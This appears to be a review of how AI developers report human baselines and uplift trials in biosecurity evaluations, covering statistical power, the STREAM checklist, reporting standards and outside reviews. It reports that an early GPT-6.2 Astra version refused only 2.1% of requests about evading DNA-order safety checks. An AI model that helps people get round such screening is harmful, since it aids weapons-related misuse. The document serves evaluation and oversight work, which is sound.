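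Marcus is right that the overall question should have had its own test. The correction makes sense when someone searches 50 results for the most striking one, but total accuracy is a natural summary, not a result picked for being striking. However, OpenAI does not say that it chose total accuracy as the main outcome before the study. It also measured completeness and speed, and critics could have picked one of those if it had been significant. If OpenAI had registered one main outcome in advance, there would have been little to dispute.

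Some of Marcus's other evidence is weaker. He noted that the biologists with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, which would happen only once in 32 times if each task were an independent coin toss. But the tasks weren't independent, because the same people did all five. If the GPT-4 group happened to include a few stronger scientists, it could have led on every task without any help from the model. He also highlighted a task on which 4 of 25 biologists with GPT-4 reached a high score, compared with 1 of 25 without it. That difference has a one-sided p-value of about 0.17, even before correcting for the fact that he picked it from ten such comparisons.

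OpenAI warned that standard statistical methods aim to prevent false positives, while false negatives may do more harm in safety testing. A developer that agrees could accept a false-positive rate of 10% or 20% for its main outcome instead of 5%, though this would lead to more unnecessary safeguards. At 20%, the Active Site trial would have had roughly 65% power to detect a doubling of the odds, by the same approximate formula.

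The Active Site trial raises the same issue on a smaller scale. Among people who attended nearly all sessions, 80% of the AI group succeeded at cell culture, compared with 62.5% of the control group (p = 0.025). The researchers did not correct for testing several tasks, arguing that each task measures a different skill. A Bonferroni correction for the four individual tasks in their plan would have lowered the threshold to 0.0125, and the result would not have been significant. With all participants included, the p-value was 0.059 even before any correction.

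### How large uplift trials are

By mid-2026, developers and researchers had published only about a dozen controlled uplift trials in biology, and most were small. The table also includes a larger study that appeared in July 2026:

| Trial | Participants | Type of task |
|---|---|---|
| RAND (2024) | 45 people in 15 teams | Attack plans |
| OpenAI (2024) | 100 people | Written questions |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 (2025) | 8 to 10 people per group | Attack plans |
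| Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) | 10 people | Laboratory work |
| SecureBio and Scale AI (2026) | 57 people | Computer-based tasks |
| Active Site (2026) | 153 people | Laboratory work |
| Amazon (2026) | 527 teams | Plans in four fields |

In the Los Alamos trial, described in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, employees without laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein fragment. If the ten participants were evenly split, even four successes in the group with AI and one in the group without it would not have been statistically significant (one-sided p = 0.10). This supports the researchers' preference for describing how people use AI rather than running formal hypothesis tests.

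The median trial size in the interviews by Paskov and colleagues was 110 people. If a trial of that size has two equal groups and 20% of the control group succeeds, the model must raise the success rate to about 45% for the trial to have 90% power. Many smaller increases would still worry a developer.

The Amazon study is the largest of these by far. Gupta and colleagues invited over 7,000 people, and more than 2,000 registered. Vetting left 527 usable teams across four fields and three experimental conditions, an average of only 44 teams per condition in each field. If the teams' scores had a standard deviation of 15 points, a comparison of two such groups would have 90% power to detect a difference of about 9 points, compared with about 21 points for groups of nine people. The study could therefore have missed a smaller effect in the three fields where it confirmed no material uplift.

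Larger trials are easier to run on harmless topics. OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* describes a randomised experiment in which more than 1,000 students worked on a university assignment. Risk as well as cost limits the size of biology trials. OpenAI deliberately limited its 2024 study to 100 people because each new participant learns something about making biological threats. Active Site avoided much of this danger by using harmless materials and unrelated tasks, so a larger trial would mainly require more money and laboratory space.

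## Proposed checklists for baselines and uplift trials

A checklist reminds developers to include details that take only a sentence to state, and it helps outsiders notice when they are missing. For example, OpenAI could say whether the 12 scientists who took TroubleshootingBench answered every question or only those in their own field, and Anthropic could define its "± 13". The most detailed checklist for model reports is STREAM, which McCaslin and colleagues published in August 2025 for benchmark tests in chemistry and biology.

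### How STREAM grades a report

STREAM has 28 criteria. Three cover the threat that a test relates to, nine cover how the test is built and graded, three cover how the model is elicited, three cover the model's scores, five cover the baseline, and five cover how the developer interprets the results. Three lead authors each drafted a version from an earlier checklist and then merged the drafts. They revised the result after comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Five people tried a near-final version on two recent model reports, and the authors reworded criteria in response.

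Each criterion has a minimum and some further requirements. A report earns one point if it includes the minimum and all or most of the rest, half a point for the minimum alone, and nothing otherwise. For example, a report that omits the time limit gets zero for test conditions, even if it describes the participants' bonuses and their average time per question.

A test doesn't normally have to meet all 28 criteria, because some are alternatives. For example, three apply only to human graders and three only to automated ones. A test with written answers, one type of grader and a human baseline has to meet 23. If a report satisfies 20 of these but gets zero on the three about the human baseline, it scores 20 / 23, or 87%, even though readers learn nothing about the people in the baseline. To guard against this, McCaslin and colleagues consider a report detailed enough for independent scrutiny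 only if it fully satisfies every criterion that applies.

### What STREAM asks about a human baseline

| Topic | Minimum (half a point) | Also needed for a full point |
|---|---|---|
| People | Number of participants; for experts, their specific fields and their education or professional experience; for others, the type of participant and some relevant background | How the developer recruited them; anything about recruitment that probably biased the sample |
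| Scores | A suitable summary, such as the average | A measure of uncertainty; clearly labelled figures; important differences between the human test and the AI test |
| Conditions | Time allowed; resources, such as internet access | Incentives; average time actually spent; any problems, such as poor motivation |

A developer who compares a model's average with the experts' 80th percentile must also explain the choice to earn full credit for scores.

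McCaslin and colleagues base part of this on a 2025 position paper about human baselines by Wei and co-authors. They cite its advice that researchers should ideally calculate in advance how many participants they need, and its warning that a test designed for models may not suit people. STREAM sets no minimum sample size, so a developer can get full marks with three participants as long as it reports that number.

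The criteria omit when participants took the test and do not explicitly cover whether they could use AI. Both gaps matter more now than in 2025. A careful answer about resources would mention AI, as the sample answer by McCaslin and colleagues does, but stating only "internet access" would meet the minimum for that item.

All the details must appear in the model report itself, even if another organisation measured the baseline. McCaslin and colleagues want readers to have all the evidence in one place so that they don't miss anything important. A link to the original paper earns no points. A developer who writes only that "expert virologists averaged 22.1%" gets half a point for the score and zero for people and conditions, however well SecureBio described them elsewhere. This is strict, but developers can comply by copying a paragraph from the original paper. They need to check that what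 they copy still holds, since xAI repeated a conclusion about cloning questions from one model card to the next after it had stopped being true.

Readers also need to know how the model was tested and scored. Other STREAM criteria cover the number of questions and runs, the uncertainty of the model's score, and whether the report gives the highest score the developer obtained. The developer should also state which scores would suggest a dangerous capability and whether it chose them before testing.

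### When there is no human baseline

A developer without a human baseline must explain why. McCaslin and colleagues expect most good reasons to be that a baseline was infeasible or would not have been informative. For full credit, the developer must give some support for its reason, such as a cost estimate or legal advice. In their sample answer, a fictional developer explains that its test falls under US export controls and that the approvals needed to recruit people would take 6 to 12 months.

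The developer must then offer another way to interpret the score. In a second example, eight biosecurity experts agree over three rounds of discussion that a score of 45% to 65% would be moderately concerning and anything above 65% highly concerning. Such a panel costs much less than testing people, but its thresholds depend on how well the experts judge the test's difficulty. A panel that had never seen the virologists' score of 22.1% might have greatly overestimated how well experts do on the test.

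One acceptable reason for skipping a baseline is that weaker models have already far outscored experts. By 2026 this was true of several well-known biology tests, so developers can often give this reason. Without a new baseline, they are likely to compare each model with the previous one. McCaslin and colleagues warn of a "ratcheting" effect, in which ever more capable comparison models make a dangerous score look normal. Developers can avoid this with little effort by continuing to report the old human score next to the new model's.

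### A model entry for a baseline

This entry covers all three criteria in the table. All the figures are invented, and they extend the example of the ten biologists.

> Ten biologists with doctorates took the same 50-question test as the model in March 2026. Four work in virology, three in cell biology and three in genetics, and they have 3 to 15 years of laboratory experience. We recruited them through a contractor and by referral. Four of the ten came from one university department, so the group may be less varied than its size suggests. Everyone received all the questions. They averaged 45% overall (95% confidence interval 34% to 56%) and 58% on questions in their own field. The model scored 60% in a single run (95% confidence interval 46% to 74%). The biologists had eight hours, could search the web but not use AI, and took 6.5 hours on average. We paid them $120 an hour plus $20 per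 correct answer. One person stopped after three hours, and we counted the unanswered questions as wrong.

The entry is under 150 words, and it changes the conclusion. The model is 15 points ahead of biologists in general but only about level with those who work in the field of the question. Without the sentence about time and web access, the grade for conditions would drop from one point to zero.

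### STREAM's advice on uplift trials

STREAM's criteria do not formally cover uplift trials. Many would still be useful, such as those on graders and on thresholds set in advance, but McCaslin and colleagues say that meeting them is not sufficient for a trial. They interviewed several people who had run such trials and put provisional, ungraded advice in an appendix.

On sampling, they want developers to say what kind of person the participants were meant to represent and how the trial defined a "novice". The report should describe recruitment and the participants' age, education and experience with biology. It should also state which effects the trial was large enough to detect.

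For the control group, the appendix recommends reporting what the researchers did to prevent rule-breaking, any notable cases, and their likely effect. Bonuses can make rule-breaking worse because they reward people in the control group for secretly using AI. In a laboratory, participants can also spoil each other's results without breaking any rules. If one person contaminates a shared work cabinet, the next few people to use it may fail as a result.

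Developers should also report what training in using AI participants received, how much experience they already had, which models they used, and whether safeguards were on. McCaslin and colleagues suggest giving both groups the same training.

None of the appendix's reporting recommendations covers how researchers assigned people to groups, how many dropped out of each group, or how uncertain the result is. Any of these can change the conclusion. In the invented trial of 40 novices, five dropouts from the control group reduced the uplift ratio from 1.5 to 1.29. McCaslin and colleagues refer developers to existing standards for these matters, mostly from medicine.

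They planned to update STREAM as the science of testing matured. Reed and colleagues applied version 1 to developers' reports in October 2025, and no second version seems to have appeared by December 2026.

### Standards for randomised trials

The best-known medical standard is CONSORT, a checklist for reporting the design, conduct and results of randomised trials, last updated in 2025. A companion standard, SPIRIT, covers the plan researchers write before a trial starts. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* notes that both have extensions for AI in medicine, but these still assume that the treatment stays the same throughout the trial, which may not be true of an AI model.

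*Principles and Guidelines* therefore adapts such standards into 33 guidelines for AI trials. Researchers should report how many people they screened, enrolled and analysed, who carried out the random assignment, and how well the graders agreed. They should also disclose any support from the company whose model they are testing, including free access to it.

It also offers a one-sentence template for stating a result, which includes the participants and task, the type of AI access, the size of the effect with its confidence interval, the comparison group and the length of the study. For the invented trial, the sentence would be: "Among novices answering laboratory questions, access to the model raised scores by 15 percentage points (95% confidence interval 5 to 25), compared with web search alone, in one five-hour session." This is much harder to misread than "1.5× uplift". A claim that does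 not fit the template probably goes beyond the evidence.

Some of the guidelines would be hard for developers to follow. For new claims about AI's effects, *Principles and Guidelines* recommends a significance threshold of 0.5% instead of the usual 5%. It also recommends that researchers without better information plan for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. At that threshold and effect size, a trial with 80% power needs about 170 to 300 people per group, while the median trial that Paskov and colleagues discuss had 110 people in total.

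The stricter threshold is better suited to a company advertising how much its product helps people than to safety testing. A trial with 90% power at the 5% threshold has only about 67% power at 0.5%, so it would miss a real effect about a third of the time. The guidelines reduce this danger somewhat by asking researchers to describe evidence as "suggestive" or "strong" instead of significant or not. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* would drop significance tests altogether, but developers could still report most of the other details on these lists.

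In 2025, RAND researchers published their own suggestions for rigorous AI evaluations, from study design to documentation. McCaslin and colleagues describe them as a checklist for conducting evaluations. The reporting items include registering the analysis in advance and giving comparison scores. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* calls for less detail about methods but recommends that developers publish uplift ratios with confidence intervals.

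### Guidance from industry and governments

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, has also proposed what to publish. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) divides information into three tiers. The first is public and includes participants' expertise in biology and experience with AI, the human scores, and limitations such as low statistical power. The second is for trusted groups, such as government agencies and other developers, and the third is private.

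This mostly agrees with STREAM on baselines but is much more restrictive on uplift trials, because it keeps their detailed methods out of the public tier. A developer could follow it and still withhold much of the task design detail that STREAM's appendix recommends reporting.

The Forum also allows the level of detail to depend on the result. Some of the experts it consulted wanted more openness when a developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability. If a model crosses a threshold, developers may keep most of the potentially harmful information private. This is sensible when the details could help an attacker, but the public then learns least about the most worrying results. An unusually short biology section could therefore be a warning sign.

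Governments have concentrated on other kinds of tests. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, published *Best Practice* in July 2026. The guide covers tests that a computer can grade. It says human baselines should be statistically robust, but leaves uplift trials out of scope and refers readers to RAND's suggestions.

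The AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a related post on the Canadian government's website, applies to all kinds of evaluations. It recommends that evaluators explain a test's purpose, methods, model settings and limitations, and disclose conflicts of interest. It has no recommendations specifically about human participants, but its advice to report confidence intervals also applies to their scores.

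SecureBio has published principles for its tests of unreleased models. They build on AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, of which SecureBio is a member. The principles mainly concern the evaluator's independence and access to the model.

| Guidance | Main subject | What it asks about people |
|---|---|---|
| STREAM, main criteria | Chemistry and biology benchmarks | Number, background, recruitment, scores, time, resources, incentives |
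| STREAM, appendix | Uplift trials | Recruitment, background, rule-breaking, AI training |
| *Principles and Guidelines* | Randomised trials of AI | Screening, assignment, dropouts, compliance, effect with interval |
| CONSORT | Medical trials | Design, conduct and results of the trial |
| RAND's suggestions | AI evaluations in general | Comparison scores |
| *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* | People working with AI | Scores with and without AI, uplift ratio with interval |
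| Frontier Model Forum | Biology evaluations | Expertise, AI experience, scores, statistical power |
| International Network | Automatically graded tests | Statistically robust baselines |
| AAIMES Network | AI evaluations in general | Nothing specific |
| SecureBio, with AEF-1 | Independent tests of models | Nothing specific |

A developer that wants to report both kinds of comparison well could use STREAM for the baseline and *Principles and Guidelines* for the trial.

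### A model entry for an uplift trial

The figures in this entry are invented too. They extend the trial of 40 novices.

> We tested whether the model helps novices solve laboratory problems. We recruited 40 adults through an online panel, none with a biology degree or more than two weeks of laboratory experience. An outside statistician randomly assigned 20 people to each group. Both groups received two hours of AI training on unrelated topics, had five hours to answer the questions, and earned $30 an hour plus $5 per correct answer. The control group could search the web on laptops that blocked AI tools and logged every site. The treatment group also had the release version of the model, with its safety filters off. We registered the main outcome, the share of 50 questions answered correctly, before the trial. Two graders who did not know which group each person was in marked the answers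 (kappa 0.8). The control group averaged 30% and the treatment group 45%, a difference of 15 points (95% confidence interval 5 to 25) and a ratio of 1.5 (1.15 to 1.95). One person in the control group left early, and we counted their unanswered questions as wrong. Two others in that group admitted using AI at home before the test. We kept all 40 people in the analysis. The trial had 80% power to detect a difference of about 14 points. We had registered 20 points as the threshold for adding safeguards. The interval includes 20, so we cannot rule out an effect of that size.

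The last two sentences are the most valuable because, without them, the developer could report that the result was below its threshold and readers would not know how easily the true effect could be above it.

### Hazardous details and third-party attestation

Developers have good reason to withhold weapons plans, scoring rubrics and lists of critical mistakes, which could help an attacker. Paskov and colleagues confirm that published trials often omit key methods for safety reasons. The case for withholding most facts about the participants is weak. The Frontier Model Forum agrees that publishing human scores would probably not increase the risk.

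STREAM lets developers omit hazardous details from a model report without losing points if they use third-party attestation. The developer shows the withheld material to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute. In the report, the developer then describes what it shared and includes a statement from that body confirming that it has seen the material.

McCaslin and colleagues say little about what the statement must contain. Readers would learn almost nothing from "We received the rubric." A more informative statement, invented here as an example, might read: "We read the full rubric and checked 20 graded plans. The rubric gives no points for length alone, and the omitted details do not affect the reported scores." This check would have been useful for Anthropic's long virology task, on which Claude Mythos 5 lost points for writing shorter answers.

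The independent body must also be free to criticise. SecureBio discloses whether a developer paid for its work and refuses funding that depends on the results. Developers can ask it to remove confidential business information from a public report, but not unfavourable findings. If SecureBio removes anything, it states whether the omission materially affects its conclusions. A government institute or another company that gives attestations could adopt the same rules.

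Redaction and attestation don't help if a developer never mentions a trial. Of the 16 trials that Paskov and colleagues discussed with researchers, nine had been published and four were under review. The researchers did not expect to publish the other three, for proprietary or security reasons. If developers registered each trial publicly before it began, outsiders would at least know it existed and could ask what happened to it.

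### Cost, haste and box-ticking

McCaslin and colleagues wanted STREAM to add little work to what a rigorous test already involves. They wrote sample answers, found that a few sentences were often enough, and included a template for developers to fill in. The two entries above suggest they are right that the answers can be short. Reporting is harder for developers who did not record the facts during the test. If nobody noted how long the biologists worked, the developer cannot recover that later. A developer that uses a baseline from another study may have to ask the original researchers for details, so McCaslin and colleagues suggest that outside evaluators complete the parts of the template they know best.

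Lack of time before a release is a more serious problem. Developers often produce model reports on tight commercial schedules, with several teams contributing. But the human baseline does not change when a new model comes out, so a developer can write that paragraph months earlier and reuse it. An uplift trial of the new model allows less preparation, but the developer can still describe the participants and methods before the results are in. STREAM also calls for reports to state how long the safety team had to consider the results before release, which helps show whether the review was rushed. The specimen answer gives two weeks.

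Box-ticking is harder to prevent. McCaslin and colleagues replaced vague questions with specific ones, such as whether someone independently reviewed the answer key. But a developer can still earn half a point for grader agreement by saying that agreement was high, without giving a number. Some items are required only "where applicable", and McCaslin and colleagues admit that outsiders will often be unable to tell when a developer has ignored one. For example, a report that omits that four of its ten experts came from the same department can still get full marks for recruitment.

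The AAIMES Network warns that overly rigid reporting formats encourage gaming. A developer might design its reports to earn a high total score and treat the remaining gaps as unimportant. Reviewers can discourage this by publishing the grade for each criterion along with the total, and by explaining which missing facts could change the conclusion.

A well-reported rule can still be a poor one. In another STREAM example, a developer commits in advance to raising the model's risk level if at least three of five warning signs occur. One sign is an uplift of 30 percentage points or more, so even an uplift of 60 points would not be enough by itself. Readers can object to this only because the developer published the rule.

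### What the law requires

According to Paskov and colleagues, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require public reporting of safety evaluations. This general duty does not guarantee that developers will publish any of the details on the checklists, because a developer can report an evaluation without saying how many people set its baseline or what resources the control group could use. The commitments in the White House accord of September 2026 are voluntary and create no legal duty to publish these details.

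The International Network notes that the safety and security chapter of the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. In an uplift trial, internal validity means that the AI caused the difference between the groups. A developer could hardly demonstrate this without recording how it assigned people to groups, who dropped out and who broke the rules. External validity means that the results hold outside the test, which depends on who took part. But a developer might be able to demonstrate all this to a regulator without publishing the details.

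## What developers' reports disclose and omit

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti were the first to grade developers' reports with STREAM, in October 2025. They chose three reports from that spring: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three came out before STREAM did, so the grades reflect what developers disclosed before they had its checklist.

### Three reports from spring 2025

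Reed and colleagues graded each biology and chemistry benchmark separately. Two of the three researchers usually read each report independently and wrote down a reason for each grade. All three then met to settle disagreements, in a few cases by majority vote. They also sent the grades to the companies' safety teams and considered objections. For Gemini, only one researcher did the first reading because they were short of time.

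| Model report | Benchmark | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | ProtocolQA, written answers | 11 of 20 |
| o3 | Long-form questions about biological risk | 8 of 22 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Subset of LAB-Bench (its best result) | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Virology test, and a test of weapons-related knowledge (its joint best results) | 5 of 19 |

These counts are generous because they include partly met criteria, which earn only half a point under STREAM. ProtocolQA's 11 of 20 could therefore be a score anywhere from 28% to 55%.

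Reed and colleagues also recorded the best grade that any report achieved on each criterion. The best grade was full credit on eight of the 23 criteria and half credit on another eight. Developers could have learned a lot from each other's reports, but one who copied the best example for every criterion would still have earned only (8 + 8 × 0.5) / 23, or 52% of the points.

None of the reports met the other seven criteria, which included giving a sample question, fully describing how the developer elicited the model's best performance, and stating which results would have changed the developer's conclusion. Anthropic, for example, reported scores on a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons without showing any of them, so readers could not tell whether the questions tested simple facts or planning. An expert score would not have helped much, because experts might do well on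 one kind of question and badly on the other.

The three companies' reports omitted different information about the virology test. OpenAI and Anthropic gave expert scores, but Google DeepMind did not, so Reed and colleagues had to add them to Google DeepMind's chart. Only Google DeepMind gave labelled confidence intervals for its model's score, so readers of the other two reports could compare the models with experts but didn't know how precise the models' scores were. Each company could have supplied what was missing in a sentence or two.

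All three reviewers helped write STREAM, so they know what each criterion means but are unlikely to conclude that one is unimportant. They acknowledge that reasonable people could disagree with some of their grades. They selected companies that already published a lot, so a typical report from that period would probably have done worse. The review covers one report per company. It excludes uplift trials because STREAM does not grade them.

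### How many developers report an uplift trial

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, checks whether they run uplift trials. In July 2025, it found that only one of seven developers, Anthropic, had reported one, its planning trial for Claude Opus 4. It listed "None" for the other six, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

In the winter 2025 edition of its *AI Safety Index*, the Future of Life Institute criticised Anthropic for having no uplift trial in its latest round of testing and listed this among the areas where the company had got worse. For the summer 2026 edition, the institute examined reports on nine developers' models and found no new uplift trial in any of them. It also found no mention of a randomised trial by OpenAI since the company's report on GPT-5.

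The count fell from one to zero because the index grades only one model per company and chose Claude Opus 4.7 for Anthropic. Anthropic had reported two trials that April for Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model with restricted access, and others for Claude Opus 4.6. If the index had graded Mythos Preview, the count would have been one of nine. It might be fairer to count the companies that have reported a trial on any of their models in the past year.

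The indicator also concerns help with dangerous tasks, so it leaves out a controlled study in which Google DeepMind tested whether conversations with Gemini change people's beliefs more than a comparison without AI does. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the largest effect was an odds ratio of 3.6, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro. Readers need the control group's result to interpret this ratio. If 10% of the control group changed their minds, an odds ratio of 3.6 means that about 29% did so with Gemini, almost three times as many. If 50% of the control group did, about 78% did so with Gemini, or about 1.6 times as many. The largest of several odds ratios also tends to exaggerate the typical effect.

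### What recent reports state about people

Sometimes a detail is missing from a model report but appears in a paper by whoever tested the people. A determined reader can find it there, although STREAM gives the developer no credit for it. Details that nobody has published are a more serious gap. The table separates the two for some of the human comparisons in reports since November 2025:

| Comparison and model | Stated in the report | Stated only elsewhere | Not stated |
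|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench, GPT-6 Astra | 19 and 12 people; doctorates; over a year of laboratory work for the 19 | | Fields, recruitment, time, tools, pay, margin of error |
| Virology test, Claude Mythos Preview | Experts' average score | Qualifications, recruitment, internet access, time per question | |
| RNA task, Claude Mythos 5.1 | 57 people; US labour market; two to three hours | | Degrees, how Dyno chose them |
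| Virology protocol trial, Claude Mythos Preview | 28 people in three groups; doctorates; 16 hours; control group with internet only | | Number of graders, blinding, agreement |
| Bacteriophage and rare-earth exercises, Claude Mythos 5.2 | 16 participants per scenario; 16 hours; everyone used the model | | Score that would have changed the decision |
| Novice laboratory trial, Gemini 3 Pro | Preliminary results from an outside laboratory | Number of people, screening, time, tools, control group, margin of error | |
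| Biology tests, Grok 4.6 | Model's scores only | | Any human comparison |

Developers usually report how many people took part and roughly how qualified they were, but they are much less consistent about reporting recruitment, tools and pay. Better incentives can shift an expert's score by more than ten points, so the missing details could matter more than the reported ones.

Information about Gemini's evaluations is spread across several documents. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for its evaluation approach. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes the framework evaluations more fully and covers risks from biology to manipulation. It includes preliminary results from a laboratory trial by Panoplia Laboratories in which novices used several models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. This appears to be the trial that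 Active Site published in February 2026. Readers who want to know how much Gemini 3.1 Pro helps novices therefore find results for a previous-generation model, averaged with those for other companies' models.

Meta compares Muse Spark with other models instead of with people. In the institute's summary of the biology tests, the comparison is with a "reference class of models". This can show whether Muse Spark adds to the risk from models already available, but not whether all of them exceed experts. Meta still treated Muse Spark as high-risk before safeguards, so the lack of a human baseline did not lead to a lenient decision in this case.

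OpenAI also uses a growing number of other comparisons. The Future of Life Institute lists nine kinds of biology evidence in the report on GPT-5.5, but gives the size of the human group for only two of them, which involved 19 and 12 scientists. OpenAI compared the model's knowledge of biochemistry with that of an earlier GPT model, and its DNA designs with those of Ledidi, a specialised design program. The institute's own records have also become more detailed. Its *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) noted only that OpenAI's report contained "human and expert baselines", without saying how many people were in them.

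OpenAI's virology test may not match the one virologists took. OpenAI used 350 questions, but the original test has 322, so at least 28 of OpenAI's questions come from outside that version. OpenAI's human threshold of 31% is still useful if the extra questions are about as hard as the rest, but readers need to know whether any virologists answered them.

### What has changed since 2024

OpenAI described the participants in its January 2024 study of GPT-4 in much more detail than those in its recent baselines. For the 2024 study, it reported their education, the length of the sessions, what the control group could use and how it scored the answers. For the groups of 19 and 12 scientists behind its 2026 baselines, it reported little more than their degrees and one summary score per test.

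The comparison is slightly unfair, because the 2024 document was a separate study written mainly to explain the method, while model reports cover many more risks and usually have to be ready by the release date. Still, Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed over time. This seems true of the tests for models, and the number of biology tests in a typical OpenAI report has grown a great deal in the same period. It does not seem true of the information about human participants.

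The human baselines have barely changed. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), published at the end of October for a life sciences model, still lists ProtocolQA, TroubleshootingBench and the virology test.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) separates the tests OpenAI uses to assess risk levels from "additional informational assessments", which helps readers see which results could affect a decision. The card also describes some new tests, including Bio-Probe, in which the model estimates the probability that an experiment will support a hypothesis (quoted in Turner, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, 2026). OpenAI collected 21 unpublished results from seven academics for this test, so the model could not have found the answers online.

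In the passage that Turner quotes, OpenAI mentions no human forecasts for Bio-Probe. The test would suit a human baseline well, since other biologists could forecast the same results without being able to look them up. The seven academics could not do so, at least for their own experiments, because they know the results. The test is also small. If each result tests one hypothesis and the model predicts 15 of the 21 correctly, its accuracy is 71%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 50% to 86%. The interval would be wider if results from the same laboratory tend to be similar.

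### The outside review of Claude Mythos 5.1

In September 2026, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 could help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. According to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the card, the experts who tested the model thought it could do most steps but left narrow gaps. Only some rated it as a knowledgeable specialist, and none rated it as a world-leading expert.

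Outside reviewers of the published evidence agreed that the model was probably below the threshold for new weapons, but objected that the decision depended too much on subjective judgments by a few people. Some of the evaluations may have involved fewer than ten experts, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. The reviewers wanted Anthropic to recruit more experts and expand its human-run evaluations, especially as models improve.

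A simple calculation supports their concern about the number of experts. If one in five qualified experts would notice that the model has a dangerous strength, perhaps because it lies in their own speciality, a panel of three would have a 51% chance (0.8³) of including no such expert. The chance falls to 13% with nine experts and to about 1% with twenty. More experts would also produce more false alarms, so Anthropic would need to decide beforehand how to treat a single dissenting expert.

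The reviewers also argued that the RNA task may have underestimated the model, because they estimated that people had 2 to 10 times its resources. Anthropic's human participants could spend two to three hours on the task. The model had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and one million tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write). The reviewers valued the tokens at $50 and an expert's time at $150 to $250 an hour. At those prices, the experts' time alone would cost $300 to $750, or 6 to 15 times as much as the tokens.

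Cost is a poor measure of effort, though. A million tokens is far more text than anyone could read or write in three hours, and Anthropic gave the model eight attempts. The reviewers' estimate is less useful than their suggestion that Anthropic repeat the task with larger token budgets and publish the scores. If three million tokens gave the same result as one million, the limit would not matter.

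The reviewers were most concerned that Anthropic had disclosed no independent assessment of the biological and chemical findings. Anthropic had given outside evaluators access to a near-final version of the model for other risks, such as autonomous behaviour. The reviewers wanted an outside body to see the unpublished evidence and ask follow-up questions, and cited SecureBio's review of one of Anthropic's earlier risk reports as an example.

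Anthropic does not appear to have replied publicly to the review. It released Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks after Mythos 5.1 and based its biology conclusion for the newer model partly on how little the two differed. If the evidence for Mythos 5.1 was too weak, the conclusion about Opus 5.5 is also less well supported.

The November card for Mythos 5.2 contains an outside assessment by METR, but it concerns AI research. METR (2026) worked under an unpaid agreement and relied on a questionnaire, an interview with a researcher and access to the model. Readers are told that METR wrote the first draft, that Anthropic could review and edit it, and that METR approved the final version.

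Anthropic's human exercises grew in November to 16 participants in each of two scenarios, compared with five teams in September. Nothing suggests that the review prompted this. The new exercises still relied on participants' own estimates instead of a control group. According to Mowshowitz, 13 of 16 people in the bacteriophage scenario and 14 of 16 in the rare-earth scenario said the task would have been impossible in 16 hours.

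Anthropic could check that claim by having as few as four such people independently try the task without the model. If half of such people could finish it, all four would fail only about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). Even one success would show that the participants' answers were unreliable, though four failures would not prove that the task is impossible without AI.

Outsiders rarely assess AI developers' biology findings. The Future of Life Institute found that none of the nine companies it examined had commissioned an independent review of their own dangerous-capability tests. From 2028, Illinois will require annual audits of whether large developers have met their obligations under the law, including those about their own safety frameworks. An auditor might therefore approve a company whose framework allows it to use small human baselines and describe them in little detail.

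### What SecureBio's reports add

SecureBio tests some of OpenAI's models before release and publishes its own findings, which gives readers a source besides the model report. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), it received access to the model on 26 October 2026, sent preliminary findings four days later and delivered its final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November. OpenAI therefore had four days to act on the final report. For GPT-5.5, SecureBio had access for only about a week.

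On the virology test, GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61%, compared with SecureBio's expert baseline of 21.6%. The more familiar figure for the virologists is an average of 22.1%, and the difference may be because SecureBio describes its baselines as medians. The model also scored about 61% on an updated version that is harder to answer with shortcuts, so shortcuts probably do not explain its lead. SecureBio ran the original test at least ten times for each version of the model, which removes most of the effect of chance on the scores.

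SecureBio leaves out questions that the model refused to answer. The choice matters, because OpenAI sometimes counts refusals as correct. Suppose a model refuses 20 of 100 questions and gets 48 of the other 80 right:

| How the evaluator treats refusals | Score |
|---|---|
| Counts them as wrong | 48% |
| Leaves them out | 60% |
| Counts them as correct | 68% |

An expert who skips a question normally gets no points for it, so a comparison treats people and the model equally only if the model's refusals also get no points. Leaving refusals out or counting them as correct is still reasonable for estimating what the model could do without safeguards. Leaving them out works best if the refused questions are about as hard as the others, while counting them as correct gives an upper limit.

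The most useful finding was about refusals rather than experts. SecureBio tested an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra with its external filters off, and the model refused only 2.1% of requests in a test about evading safety checks on DNA orders. Comparable versions of earlier models had refused all of them. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout. If SecureBio had only checked the figures in OpenAI's system card, it might not have found the problem.

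SecureBio has several rules that make its results easier to trust. It asks for model versions without safety filters and states publicly if its access was too limited. It keeps some questions private and compares scores on them with scores on the rest, which can reveal whether a model was trained on the test. It publishes corrections if it finds errors.

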